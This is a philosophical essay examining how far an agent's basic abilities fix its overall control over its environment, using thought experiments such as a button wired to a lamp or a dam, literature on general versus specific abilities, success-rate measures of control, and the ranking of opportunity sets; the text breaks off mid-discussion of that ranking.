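# How far an agent's abilities fix its overall control over its environment

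## The claim that abilities fix control

An agent's abilities are the things it can do, and its control over its environment is the extent to which it can make things around it turn out as it intends. Agents with greater abilities usually have more control. An adult who can walk, speak and use her hands controls far more of what happens around her than a newborn does. But an agent's control can shrink while its abilities stay the same. A prisoner can move her arms and legs in a cell just as she could at home, but moving them has much less effect. How far, then, do an agent's abilities determine its control?

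This question spans several fields. Philosophers of action have written about what abilities are, political theorists about freedom and power, and computer scientists about how to quantify control. They use different vocabularies, so a few terms need defining first.

### Agents and what they do directly

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an *agent* as a being with the capacity to act. Looser definitions include too much. Ferrero points out in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022) that if an agent is whatever makes things happen, then the sun is an agent when it causes sunburn, and so is the vinegar that curdles milk. Unlike vinegar, a dog chasing a ball has a goal and some readiness to adjust when an obstacle gets in the way. The dog is still an agent while it sleeps, because it can have a capacity without using it.

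The *environment* is everything outside the agent that helps determine the results of its actions. A cook's environment includes the stove, the gas supply and the neighbour who may interrupt by ringing the doorbell. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* calls an agent together with its environment a *world*. This term is useful for comparing cases, since two worlds can contain the same agent in different surroundings.

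People do most things by doing other things. Someone opens a door by pushing it, and pushes it by moving her arm, but she does not ordinarily move her arm by doing something else. A *basic action* is something an agent does directly, not by doing something else, and a *basic ability* is an ability to perform such an action. Raising an arm is the usual example of a basic action; for a different kind of agent, it might be emitting a signal.

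In a well-known example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a man flips a switch, which turns on the light and also, without his meaning to, alerts a burglar. Davidson held that the man performs only one action, a movement of his body, and that flipping the switch, lighting the room and alerting the burglar are descriptions of that action in terms of its consequences. He concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." Others, such as McGinn in *Action and Trying*, hold that only the trying is basic and that even the rising of the arm depends on the world. On either view, what an agent brings about depends partly on things beyond the basic action, so two people who move their fingers in exactly the same way may end up doing very different things.

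### Control over one thing and over many

*Control over an outcome* is the degree to which an agent can reliably bring about or prevent that outcome, as it intends. The word "reliably" excludes luck. A woman who throws a fair die and gets a six was able to get one, in the thin sense in which anybody is able to do what they in fact do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains that Alfred Mele distinguishes this sense from ability with control. If she instead places the die on the table with the six facing up, she controls the result. There can be degrees of control between these two cases.

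Control does not require constant interference. Ferrero observes that an agent may let events run while they are going her way, as long as she watches them and could step in. A cyclist who coasts downhill with her fingers on the brakes controls her speed the whole way down, even when she isn't braking.

An agent's *overall control* is its combined control over all the outcomes open to it in an environment. A train driver's overall control includes her control over the train's speed, where in the station it stops and when the whistle sounds, but not over which track it takes, because the signaller chooses that. Adding up such different items is hard, but for now the idea only has to be clear enough for comparing obvious cases.

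### What it means for one thing to fix another

In metaphysics, an *intrinsic property* is one that a thing shares with every exact duplicate of it, whatever surrounds the duplicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) illustrates this test, which is David Lewis's, with mass and weight. An astronaut on the Moon keeps her mass but loses most of her weight, an extrinsic property, though nothing inside her need have changed. A distant event can also change a thing's extrinsic properties. Xanthippe became a widow the moment her husband Socrates died, though his death was not in itself a change in her.

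Basic abilities seem to be intrinsic. Kadri Vihvelin uses the term *narrow ability* for abilities that agents have because of their internal constitution, so exact duplicates living under the same laws of nature share all their narrow abilities. Whether every basic ability is narrow is disputed. Control, like widowhood, seems to depend partly on things outside the agent. An electrician who cuts a cable in the cellar can, without touching the woman upstairs, reduce what she can do with her light switch.

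Philosophers say that B supervenes on A when there can be no difference in B without a difference in A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same colours in the same places as the original, but it would sell for much less at Sotheby's. So the arrangement of colours supervenes on the painting's microphysical make-up and its price does not.

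The word "can" in the definition means that two paintings with the same molecules and different colours must be impossible, not merely that no such pair exists. "Impossible" can mean ruled out by logic or ruled out by the laws of nature. For questions about control, the second standard is strict enough, since the dependence would fail if physics allowed even one pair of agents with the same abilities and different control.

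If B supervenes on A, then two things that are the same in respect of A must be the same in respect of B. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* calls this determination, and it is what "fix" means in the claim that abilities fix control. Determination does not by itself explain why B is as it is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience*, philosophers have long worried that when two things vary together, this may only be a sign that one depends on the other. For example, the volume of a perfect sphere fixes its surface area and the surface area fixes its volume, but it would be strange to say that each is the reason for the other. So even if abilities did fix control, it would remain an open question whether an agent has its control *because of* its abilities.

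### The button and the four claims

A hypothetical agent has one basic ability, which is to press a button or leave it alone. Pressing is basic for this agent in the way that moving a finger is for a person, and the agent chooses once. Exact duplicates of it are placed in three worlds. In the first, the button goes down and nothing else happens. In the second, pressing the button lights a lamp wired to it. In the third, pressing the button starts a motor wired to it, which opens a dam above an inhabited valley. Each agent knows what its own button does.

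The claim that abilities fix control can mean at least four things. Below, C(a, e) is the overall control of agent a in environment e, and a and b are agents with the same basic abilities.

- EQUALITY: the same basic abilities give the same overall control in any environment. C(a, e) equals C(b, f), whatever environments e and f may be.
- COMPARABILITY: the same basic abilities give roughly similar overall control. C(a, e) and C(b, f) may differ, but never by much.
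- CEILING: basic abilities set an upper limit on overall control. There is some amount that C(a, e) never exceeds, whatever e may be.
- JOINT: basic abilities and environment together fix overall control. C(a, e) equals C(b, e) whenever the environment is the same for both.

EQUALITY is the claim that overall control supervenes on basic abilities alone, and JOINT is the claim that it supervenes on abilities and environment together. EQUALITY is the strongest of the four claims and implies the others. If agents with the same basic abilities have equal control, then their control is similar (COMPARABILITY), the amount they share is a limit (CEILING), and abilities and environment together fix that amount (JOINT). COMPARABILITY implies CEILING, because amounts that never differ by much cannot increase without limit. CEILING does not imply COMPARABILITY, at least where the limit is high, because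 an agent might have no control in one environment and reach its limit in another. JOINT puts no bound on how much control varies between environments, so a person can accept it and reject the other three.

EQUALITY is a claim about every environment, so one pair of cases can refute it. The agent at the dead button controls only the button's position, while its duplicate in the second world also controls a lamp. A defender could reply that control stops at the button, so that lamps and dams are never under anyone's control, and Davidson's remark about nature might seem to support this. But "control" would then cover only basic actions. EQUALITY would be true but almost uninformative, and it would not reassure anyone worried about who controls the dam.

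Whether COMPARABILITY is plausible depends on how one counts outcomes. If overall control is the number of yes-or-no outcomes beyond the button that the agent can settle, the three worlds score zero, one and one. Someone could call that a narrow spread, unless they think the gap between no control and a little is the widest there is. If outcomes are instead weighted by how much depends on them, a lit lamp and a flooded valley count very differently, and COMPARABILITY looks as doubtful as EQUALITY. Nothing in the example shows which way of counting is right.

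The button does not refute CEILING. In each of the three worlds the agent has only two options, so it can sort the possible futures into at most two groups, however large the machinery behind the button. A mathematical proof that one measure of control has a ceiling starts from this observation. If control is measured by the stakes, a limit is harder to find, because one can always imagine a bigger dam, and the ability to press a button does not determine how big the dam can be.

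The three worlds are also consistent with JOINT, because the wiring differs wherever control does. This is a weak test, however, since the agents are exact duplicates and only their surroundings vary. A harder test would hold the wiring and the basic abilities constant and vary something else about the agent, such as whether it knows what the button does.

### Agency, freedom and power

Which of the four claims is true affects how people ascribe agency. Timpe (2018), in *Agency and Disability*, describes agents as things that exercise a kind of causal control originating at least partly within them, but also uses "agency" for the whole set of capacities behind characteristic human activities. It would hardly matter which of these one measured if EQUALITY were true, but if it is false, an agent's control may vary while its capacities stay the same. Schaul and Singh (2025) and their co-authors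 define agency in terms of control, as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that any measurement of it is relative to a frame of reference.

On Dung's account in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, a system's agency depends on its goal-directedness, its autonomy, and its abilities to plan ahead, act for reasons and affect the surrounding world directly. *Agency from a causal perspective* likewise includes influence among the dimensions of agency, with a language model as the example. The model's influence depends heavily on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of members of the public, yet the program could be the same in both cases. Either the model becomes more of an agent when its makers open it to the public, which sounds odd, or influence is separate from agency and should be scored separately.

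The stakes for freedom are more practical. Mayr (2023) remarks in *Adaptive abilities* that abilities determine what options people have for action, and on many views a person is free to the extent that she has options. Israel, Macken and Perry (1999), in *Prolegomena to a Theory of Disability, Inability and Handicap*, show how much these options also depend on the building. Without stairs, a ramp or a lift, hardly anyone can get from the first floor to the second. If there are only stairs, people who cannot walk are stuck while the rest go up. If a ramp or a lift is added, very few people are stuck, although their bodies have not changed. Someone who held EQUALITY, or even COMPARABILITY, would expect that only training or medicine could do much to widen a person's options, and on that view the money for the lift would be better spent elsewhere.

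Power between people raises the same issue. *Studying Power*, from Who Rules America, starts from Bertrand Russell's definition of power as the ability to produce intended and foreseen effects. This makes power sound like a property of a person, as strength is. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* instead describes power *over* someone as always a relation between two actors, based on resources that one has and that serve the other's goals. A baker with the only bread in town has power over a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten elsewhere, the baker loses that power, though he can still do everything he could do before.

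## What it means to have the same abilities

After his customer has eaten elsewhere, the baker can still knead dough and carry trays as well as before, but he can no longer get the customer to sweep his shop in return for a loaf. His abilities are unchanged if only what is in the baker himself counts, but they have shrunk if what he is in a position to get done counts too. Any claim that two agents have the same abilities is ambiguous in this way, and the meaning of EQUALITY depends on which sense of "abilities" is used.

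### Ability and opportunity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the usual distinction between general and specific abilities with two well-trained tennis players. One is standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball, while the other has neither and is miles from a court. Both have the *general ability* to serve, because an agent keeps a general ability even without an opportunity to exercise it. Only the player at the line has the *specific ability*, which is the general ability together with the opportunity to exercise it now.

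English uses "can" and "able" for both, and sometimes for the opportunity alone. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle 2022) gives the example of a British citizen who is able to apply for a passport, in the sense that he is entitled to, even if he could never fill in the form correctly.

Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which exact duplicates share, from *wide abilities*, which agents have because of both their internal constitution and their surroundings. This distinction differs from the one between general and specific abilities. A heavily sedated pianist lacks the narrow ability to play because of the state of her body, but on Vihvelin's view she may still have the general ability, since she has the narrow one at most other times. Two pianists could therefore have the same general abilities while one is sedated and the other is awake, and nobody would expect them to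 have equal control at that time. A fair test of EQUALITY has to compare agents with the same narrow abilities, because otherwise a difference in control may simply reflect a difference inside the agents.

The word "general" is ambiguous. An ability may be general because an agent can have it without an opportunity to use it, or because it covers many circumstances, and Kittle argues that writers on free will sometimes conflate the two senses. His main example has four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards. Marvin can do it only while listening to one song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can do it to any music. None of them can do it in silence. In a silent room all four lack the opportunity, yet their abilities still differ, so the difference must lie within their general abilities. Kittle calls Margot's ability more generic than Marvin's because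 it covers more circumstances, and calls Marvin's more specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses *global* and *local* for this contrast, which avoids using "specific" in two senses.

On Kittle's account, every general ability has a set of *definitional circumstances*, the circumstances against which one assesses whether an agent has it. An opportunity to use the ability is any actual situation that matches those circumstances. Marvin has, all day long, the ability to memorise cards while his song is playing, but he gets an opportunity to use it only when somebody puts the song on. Assessing everyone in "normal" circumstances would not help, because memory competitions usually take place in near silence, where all four would fail.

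Someone who lists "can memorise a pack of cards" among both Marvin's and Margot's abilities will count them as equal in that respect. But if the only music in the building is Bach, Margot succeeds and Marvin fails. This is not a counterexample to EQUALITY, because a more careful list would have shown that their abilities already differed.

Kittle sees no natural limit to how finely we can divide abilities. A nervous learner called Dan can drive only on wide, straight roads in good weather with no traffic. That is still a real ability, because he could drive a friend's boxes down such a road on a Sunday, whereas someone who has never sat in a car could not. Kittle even accepts the ability to beat a tennis champion who is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill, which a mediocre player has but a non-player lacks. Kittle adds that a single set of intrinsic properties may underlie many of these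 abilities. If intrinsic properties underlie them all, exact duplicates share every ability, however finely we divide them, and that is a good reason to test EQUALITY on duplicates.

### The means at hand

Political theorists make a similar distinction for a different purpose. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), Peter Morriss contrasts ability with *ableness*, which is what a person can do with their actual means and circumstances. A woman with sound teeth and a healthy stomach has the ability to eat steak, but she lacks the ableness if she has no money and nobody will give her any.

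Some abilities depend on means so closely that the two are hard to separate. Kittle quotes a conversation in which a doctor is shocked that a patient with crippled hands is able to write. Her husband explains that she uses a wand to touch the keys of a very sensitive keyboard. If a thief took the equipment, she would keep the general ability to write with a wand and a keyboard of that kind, but she would lose the ableness to write. Another woman with equally crippled hands might use a wand just as well but never have been able to afford one. The two women would always have had the same general ability, but only the first would have had the ableness to write, and only until the theft.

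The economist Amartya Sen made a related point about equality. He argues that people with the same goods may have very different *capabilities*, the things they are really free to do or be. What a person gets out of a good depends on *conversion factors*, which writers on the subject usually sort into personal, social and environmental. A bicycle gives someone with strong legs a way to get to market, but it helps her less if the roads are muddy and not at all if custom forbids women to cycle. Sen was arguing against judging people's situations by their goods alone, so he held the goods fixed and varied the people. To test EQUALITY, one instead holds the person fixed and varies the goods, roads and customs from village to village, which changes her capability to get to market without changing her general ability to ride.

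Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that Sen's capabilities reduce to individual power, and that Morriss's distinction matters for how to measure them. Morriss had warned against the "vehicle fallacy", the mistake of reducing a power to the resource behind it. (The term "vehicle" comes from Anthony Kenny, whose example was the alcohol that gives whisky its power to intoxicate.) Dowding replies that this is not a fallacy if we measure resources relative to what other people have. At an auction, the same bidder with the same £1,000 can get the painting if her only rival has £900, but not if he has £1,100 and is willing to outbid her.

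If Dowding is right, an agent's ableness depends on what others own, and perhaps on what they are likely to do, as well as on her own body and belongings. Two agents with the same ableness must therefore live in environments that are alike in a great many respects, so holding ableness fixed is a poor way to find out what happens as environments change.

### Who chooses the situations that count

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, offers a single account of general and specific abilities. On her *success view*, an agent has the ability to do A if she does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do A. The proportion is her *modal success rate*:

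modal success rate = (relevant situations in which she intends to do A and does it) ÷ (relevant situations in which she intends to do A)

An agent's modal success rate is different from her track record, which covers only her actual attempts. A darts player who has thrown only three times and hit the bull's eye each time has a perfect track record, but her modal success rate may be very low. Her track record is only evidence of that rate. The simple ratio is an approximation of the rate, because Jaster gives some situations more weight than others.

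Whether an ability is general or specific depends on which situations we count. For a general ability, we hold the agent's stable features fixed and let the rest vary, while for a specific ability we also hold fixed the details of the agent's present situation. In Jaster's example, Fred has a broken arm. If we count situations where he has his usual muscles and sense of balance, whatever the state of his arm, he does a handstand in most of those where he intends to. If we count only situations where his arm is broken, he almost never does. So he has the general ability to do a handstand but lacks the specific one.

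According to Jaster, the context of whoever ascribes an ability determines which situations are relevant and in what proportion of them the agent must succeed. Suppose that an archer hits the target in eight out of ten situations in still air and in one out of ten in a gale. The organiser of an indoor contest counts only the still-air situations and gets a success rate of 80 per cent. A gamekeeper who counts equal numbers of both gets 45 per cent. If both require a rate of at least half, the organiser can truly say that the archer is able to hit the target, and the gamekeeper can truly say that she is not.

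A further technical difficulty is that there seem to be infinitely many possible situations, and it is unclear what a proportion of an infinite set means. Kittle, whose own account relies on a similar idea, admits that he needs a solution and leaves the question open.

Whether two agents have the same abilities depends on the situations in which we compare them. Suppose two marathon runners are exact duplicates, but one lives in Sumatra and the other at the North Pole. If we hold each runner's own weather fixed, we assess one in the heat and the other in the cold, and may well conclude that their abilities differ. If we let the weather vary for both, we assess them over the same situations and conclude that their abilities are the same. Both procedures are acceptable, but they answer different questions, so whether the runners have the same abilities has no answer until we specify which situations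 we mean. Abilities are still not arbitrary, because once we have specified the situations, how often each runner would finish in them doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

### The key and the changed lock

Using duplicates as a test assumes that abilities are intrinsic, and Vihvelin builds this into her definition. According to Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vihvelin holds that an agent has an ability only if some intrinsic property of hers, together with her choosing or trying to act, would be her whole contribution to causing the act. Jaster disagrees, because some general abilities depend on things outside the agent. The ability to baptise depends on social practices, the ability to impress John depends on John, and the ability to recognise a particular building depends on what it looks like. A priest's exact duplicate on a planet without religion could pour the water and speak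 the words, but he would not baptise anyone. In Jaster's view, the features behind a general ability must be stable and are usually, but not always, intrinsic.

Jennifer McKitrick argued for the same conclusion about dispositions in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003). A disposition is a property, such as fragility, that a thing has even while it is not showing it. McKitrick's best-known example is a key that has the power to open a certain door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses that power, though its metal and shape stay the same. An exact duplicate of the key would not open the door either, so the power was not intrinsic to the key.

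One reply is that the key still has its power and the new lock merely masks it. A *mask* stops a disposition from showing but does not remove it. In Vetter's examples, a glass packed in bubble wrap is still fragile though it will not break, and a golfer keeps her ability to sink a putt even when a gust of wind blows it off course.

However, comparing the wrong lock to bubble wrap proves too much. Any key would open the door if someone fitted a lock to suit it, so if the wrong lock only masks a key's power, every key has the power to open every door. Saying that this key opens this door would then not distinguish it from any other key. Bubble wrap is different because some wrapped objects would not break even if someone unwrapped and dropped them.

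It is better to distinguish two powers. The key has the power to open locks of a certain shape, which it keeps for as long as its own shape lasts. It also had the power to open that door, which depended on the door's lock. Dowding similarly remarks that dispositions need to be defined by the conditions under which they hold, so a scientific definition of fragility would mention temperature. Once the description includes the conditions, defenders of intrinsic dispositions can attribute the first power to the key, and McKitrick can attribute the second. They may still disagree about which should be called a disposition, but we can compare agents without settling that.

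The agent whose button lights a lamp has something like each of these powers, since it can press buttons and can light that lamp by pressing one. When an electrician disconnects the lamp, the agent loses the power to light it but keeps the power to press buttons. The priest's case is similar, since he baptises by doing something else. These examples show that some non-basic abilities are extrinsic. They leave open whether basic abilities are extrinsic too, and the answer depends on which abilities are basic.

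### How basic is basic enough?

Raising an arm is a basic action, but a person can't do it while the arm is strapped to a table. They keep the general ability to raise it, just as a tennis player without a racquet keeps the general ability to serve, but they lose the specific ability. Something an agent could do whatever its surroundings would have to come earlier in the process, such as tensing the muscles, sending signals to them, or trying to raise the arm.

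In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz makes the same retreat by asking what people ought to do when they lack information. He adapts a case of Frank Jackson's in which a doctor, Jill, should give her patient drug A. Suppose that, without her knowledge, someone has thrown drug A away and put a lethal drug in its packaging. Jill cannot give drug A, so it seems wrong to say that she ought to. Given her information, she ought to give the drug in that packaging. But she might be about to have a seizure that keeps her from opening it, in which case she ought only to try. Schwarz ends this series with a "willing", his placeholder for whatever an agent can be certain of being able to do.

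Schwarz explains willings by imagining how to build a robot. Its designers could have it choose between bodily movements, such as raising its left arm, but if the robot is next to a wall, the signal that normally raises the arm will press it against the wall instead. Depending on the slope and the wind, the same signal may speed the robot up or slow it down. Schwarz would therefore have the robot choose between internal commands, X1, X2, X3 and so on, and store separately what each is likely to cause in various conditions. These commands name no real events. X2 does not mean "raise the left arm" or even "send current down the red wire", because with a low battery the robot might choose X2 without any current flowing. Schwarz suspects that people work in roughly this way, and he concludes that willings are fictions, though deliberation may need them.

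Schwarz uses willings to explain how agents think about their options, not to measure what two agents have in common, and they would be a poor measure of that. Two robots could have the same set of commands even if one has working arms and the other has no limbs. By this measure they would share all their basic abilities, yet their control could differ even in identical surroundings. One would then have to give up JOINT or count the robots' bodies as part of their environment. That seems a serious drawback, even if it secures a level of ability that nothing outside can disturb.

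Agents may not always be able to form an intention or try to act. Jaster holds that a brainwashed member of a cult may be unable to form the intention to leave, and many philosophers say the same of someone with a severe phobia of spiders who has to touch one. But Schwarz thinks phobias make the act extremely unattractive without removing the option. People also do many things without being aware of trying. Vetter mentions scratching one's nose while thinking, and the small movements that keep a cyclist upright on a wet road. Both seem to be exercises of abilities, but neither seems to begin with a decision or an attempt.

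It is more practical to compare agents by their output, which is the signal that leaves the robot's processor or the nerve impulse on its way to the arm. Unlike a willing, an output is a real event, and neither a wall nor a strap prevents it. A flat battery does, but that fault is inside the robot, so a duplicate would share it. Output is less exposed to outside interference than the movement of an arm, though extreme temperatures could still affect it.

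Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, give reasons to doubt that the leading theories of ability can determine which level is the right one. On the classical theory, a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. An old counterexample is a woman with a pathological fear of red sweets, which remind her of drops of blood. Her phobia prevents her from trying to take one, but if she did try she would succeed, because in that case the phobia would have gone.

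Two recent theories avoid this result. Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan say that a person can do something if some option is practically available to her and she would do the thing if she tried to take that option. David Lewis, in notes published after his death, says that she can do it if some basic action of hers would amount to doing it and no obstacle prevents her from performing that action. An obstacle, for Lewis, is something that would still prevent her if things were slightly different. The phobia makes taking a sweet unavailable on the first theory and is an obstacle on Lewis's. But Kearl and Wallace object that both theories start from actions that the agent is already able to perform, and do not explain what that ability consists in. They allow that a theory of the meaning of sentences with "can" may take basic actions for granted, but they reject using such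 a theory to explain what abilities are. Based on the record so far, they expect future theories of this type to fail in the same way.

One can still compare agents by stipulating which actions are basic and listing them, without explaining what makes them possible. Lewis's formula helps because it separates whether an agent can perform a basic action from what that action amounts to. There is no obstacle to pressing the button in any of the three worlds described earlier, but the wiring makes pressing it amount to lighting a lamp in only one of them.

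### A dilemma for EQUALITY

These distinctions support an argument against EQUALITY, the claim that agents with the same basic abilities have the same overall control in any environment:

1. Either agents must have the same opportunities in order to have the same abilities, or they need not.
2. If they must, then they have the same abilities only when their environments allow them to bring about and prevent the same things.
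3. Agents who can bring about and prevent the same things have nearly the same overall control, more or less by definition.
4. If they need not, then agents can have the same abilities in environments where their actions have different results.
5. When the same actions have different results, the agents' overall control can differ.
6. So EQUALITY is either close to trivial or open to counterexample.

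EQUALITY can't be saved by a middle position between the two options in the first premise, one that counts only the opportunity to perform basic actions. On this position, an agent with a strapped arm doesn't have the same abilities as an agent with a free one, which seems right. But all three agents with buttons have the opportunity to press them and the same specific ability to do so, and they still differ in what they control. To exclude such cases, a defender of EQUALITY would have to count the opportunity for everything that an agent does *by* pressing, including what she does to lamps and dams, and then EQUALITY would no longer be a claim about basic abilities.

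The third premise includes the word "nearly" because ability has a threshold and control comes in degrees. Two pilots may both count as able to land in fog even if one succeeds 99 times in 100 and the other 90. Requiring the agents to be equally reliable as well would remove this difference. EQUALITY would then mean that agents with the same control over each outcome have the same control over all of them together, which hardly anyone would deny. It also would not apply when an agent moves to surroundings with different opportunities, because the agent would no longer count as having the same abilities.

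McKitrick's key might lead someone to reject the fourth premise and claim that abilities are extrinsic, so that agents in different environments seldom share them. But this counts the environment among the abilities, which leads back to the second premise. Appealing only to willings does not help either, because agents who share only their willings have less in common than duplicates do, so it is easier to find two with different control.

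The fifth premise remains, and the dead button and the lamp already support it. Someone could reject it by saying that control ends at the button, but this is harder to believe about two people, one of them locked in a room, than about an imaginary button-presser. If the premise holds, even a small difference in control refutes EQUALITY. COMPARABILITY is harder to refute because only a large difference would refute it, and we need a way to measure control to say what counts as large.

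## Control over one outcome and control overall

An agent's control over one outcome is easier to measure than its control over everything it can affect. For a single outcome, the basic question is how often the agent would bring it about if it intended to. Philosophers of action have studied that question, and political theorists and economists who write about freedom have done most of the work on how to add up many outcomes.

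### Success that an agent can repeat

Shepherd's *The Shape of Agency* (2021) begins with plans. A *plan-state* is a mental state, such as an intention, that represents something as to be done and helps move the agent towards doing it. Its content includes a goal, the steps towards it and their order. Two bakers may follow the same recipe with different plans if one wants a cake and the other wants to find out whether the recipe works. A flat, burnt cake would disappoint the first, but the second would have learned what he wanted to know.

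An agent succeeds to the extent that what she does matches her plan. A basketball player may intend the ball to drop through the hoop without touching anything. She has nearly done what she planned if it falls in after hitting the rim and backboard, but she hasn't come close if it misses everything.

But an outcome may match an agent's intention perfectly by luck. Shepherd imagines Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who has just seen a film about believing in oneself. He shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run, as he intended. To find out how much control Frankie had, we keep his intention the same and change other things slightly. For example, the ball might arrive one mile an hour faster or an inch lower, or his muscles might be a little more tired. He misses in nearly all these variations, so he had hardly any control over whether he hit a home run.

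Control, for Shepherd, is success that an agent could repeat, even when conditions get harder. Its degree is a success rate. For a goal G and a set of circumstances C:

control over G in C = (circumstances in C in which the agent achieves G) ÷ (all the circumstances in C)

In every circumstance in C, the agent must have a plan that includes G, and the plan must help cause what she does. Suppose Bill throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 circumstances and hits it 11 times, so his control over hitting it is 0.11. He gets within one inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control at those looser standards is 0.46 and 0.82.

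The formula resembles Jaster's modal success rate. Jaster asks whether the rate is high enough for the agent to count as having an ability, whereas Shepherd is interested in the rate itself. He also thinks that a good theory would explain what agents are able to do in terms of what they control.

### Which circumstances count

A set of circumstances that contained only Frankie's home run and one miss would give him an uninformative success rate of one half. Shepherd asks for a set so large that adding more cases barely changes the rate, and for a clear statement of what stays fixed and what varies. Beyond that, he thinks the choice of circumstances depends on the purpose of the inquiry, much as Jaster thinks it depends on the context. An amateur may throw well only in his own pub with his own darts, while a professional throws well in any pub with most darts.

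One agent can therefore have several degrees of control over the same goal at the same time. Shepherd imagines an agent whose anxiety, tiredness and surroundings may all vary, and makes up figures for its control: 0.8 across one set of circumstances, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third. He considers pooling the sets to get one basic level of control, but decides against it because a low average might come from nerves, tired muscles or obstacles, and the average wouldn't show which. He suggests that an agent's control is more like a histogram with many dimensions than a single number. As a result, we often can't expect a clear answer about which of two agents has more control over a goal.

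Shepherd finds the same difficulty with fragility, in an example from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman. Humans are too weak to break one object, but a giant could break it easily. A second object breaks under very light pressure but is safe from giants, who cannot press lightly. The two might break in the same proportion of all possible cases. Humans would call only the second object fragile, while giants would call only the first fragile. Shepherd thinks it reasonable to say that neither is more fragile without qualification.

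The choice of circumstances matters a great deal for COMPARABILITY, the claim that agents with the same basic abilities never differ much in overall control. Like the marathon runners in Sumatra and at the North Pole, exact duplicates come out equal if we assess them over one shared set of circumstances. But this does not tell us how much control each of them has where it actually is. If we assess each over the circumstances it meets in its own surroundings, their rates can be as far apart as rates can be. The agent whose button works a lamp lights it whenever it means to, a rate of 1. Its duplicate at the dead button could sit next to an identical lamp and never light it, a rate of 0. (Tiredness and anxiety are inside the agent, so a comparison of environments has to hold them fixed.)

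This large difference in control over one outcome does not by itself refute COMPARABILITY, which is about overall control. An agent that loses control over a lamp may gain control over a radio, so its overall control might stay much the same.

### Adjusting along the way

A success rate measures how often an agent achieves the outcome it intended, but not how it does so. In *Adaptive abilities*, Mayr and Vetter argue that the leading theories of ability leave out part of control because they cover only whether an agent does something. On those theories, an agent has control because she would do the thing if she chose to. But a lecturer who gives a 45-minute talk also controls *how* she gives it. She shortens a part when time is running out and responds to her audience's expressions, and she could not have decided on all of these adjustments at the start.

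Mayr and Vetter call this feature of abilities *adaptivity* and explain it with two layers of powers. An archer has the power to hit the target and simpler powers, such as drawing the bow and holding a posture. She also has *meta-powers*, such as monitoring her progress, interrupting what she is doing and comparing the importance of her goals. The two layers must be connected, because an archer who noticed every change in the wind but always shot the same way would not be adaptive.

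On this view an agent can exercise an ability and still fail. Anna, an accomplished archer, does everything right, but a gust of wind carries her arrow off course. Bela, a novice, hits the target by coincidence. Shepherd could agree about both cases, since Anna would succeed in most similar circumstances and Bela in hardly any. Mayr and Vetter still regard adaptivity as richer than Shepherd's control, because it also concerns how an action fits with the agent's other goals.

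Success rates can still reflect much of what Mayr and Vetter have in mind. Suppose two archers, Ines and Rolf, are equally strong and can draw, aim and release equally well. In still air, each hits the target with eight out of ten arrows. In gusts, Ines watches a flag near the target and shifts her aim, and she hits with six out of ten. Rolf shoots as he does in still air and hits with two.

At a sheltered range where only one shot in ten meets a gust, the two archers' overall success rates are 0.78 and 0.74, and it would take a great many shots to tell them apart. If half the shots meet gusts, the rates are 0.70 and 0.50. On a hilltop where every shot meets a gust, they are 0.60 and 0.20. So a success rate reflects an agent's adaptivity only if the circumstances require some adjustment.

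The two archers are also a problem for JOINT, the claim that basic abilities and environment together fix overall control. Ines and Rolf stand in the same wind, and if the basic abilities are drawing, aiming and releasing, they share those too. Yet Ines has more control over where her arrows land, and we have no reason to think that Rolf makes up for it with more control over other outcomes. A defender of JOINT would have to count responding to the wind as a basic ability too.

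### From one outcome to many

Mayr and Vetter discuss a runner who must save enough strength on the first lap of a race to run the others. She may be able to run a very fast first lap, and able to finish the race, but unable to do both. Her separate success rates for the two goals would not show this. An agent's overall control therefore depends on which goals it can achieve together, as well as on how reliably it can achieve each one.

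Writers on freedom have a similar problem. They know, or assume, which particular things a person is free to do, and want to say how free she is overall. Their methods are useful here, but freedom is not quite the same as control. Huseynli's *Bivalent Social Freedom* follows Morriss in treating ability as a relation between an agent and an action, while freedom also involves an obstacle, present or absent. Many political theorists count only obstacles that other people create. On their view, a driver is unfree to go on if striking workers have blocked the road, but merely unable to go on if a landslide has blocked it. Either way, she has lost the same control over where she ends up. When we borrow from these theorists, we should therefore treat an option as closed whatever has closed it.

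### Counting options

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank *opportunity sets*. An opportunity set is a collection of options from which a person can choose exactly one. They proposed three axioms, which van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, sets out as follows:

- INDIFFERENCE: any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
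- STRICT MONOTONICITY: a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- INDEPENDENCE: adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

Only one ranking satisfies all three. It ranks sets by their number of options, so sets with the same number rank equally.

Suppose that one café serves tea and coffee and another serves milk and juice. By INDIFFERENCE, {tea} and {milk} offer the same freedom. If we add coffee to both, INDEPENDENCE makes {tea, coffee} equal to {milk, coffee}. Likewise, {coffee} and {juice} are equal, so adding milk to both makes {milk, coffee} equal to {milk, juice}. Therefore {tea, coffee} and {milk, juice} offer the same freedom, whatever the drinks are like.

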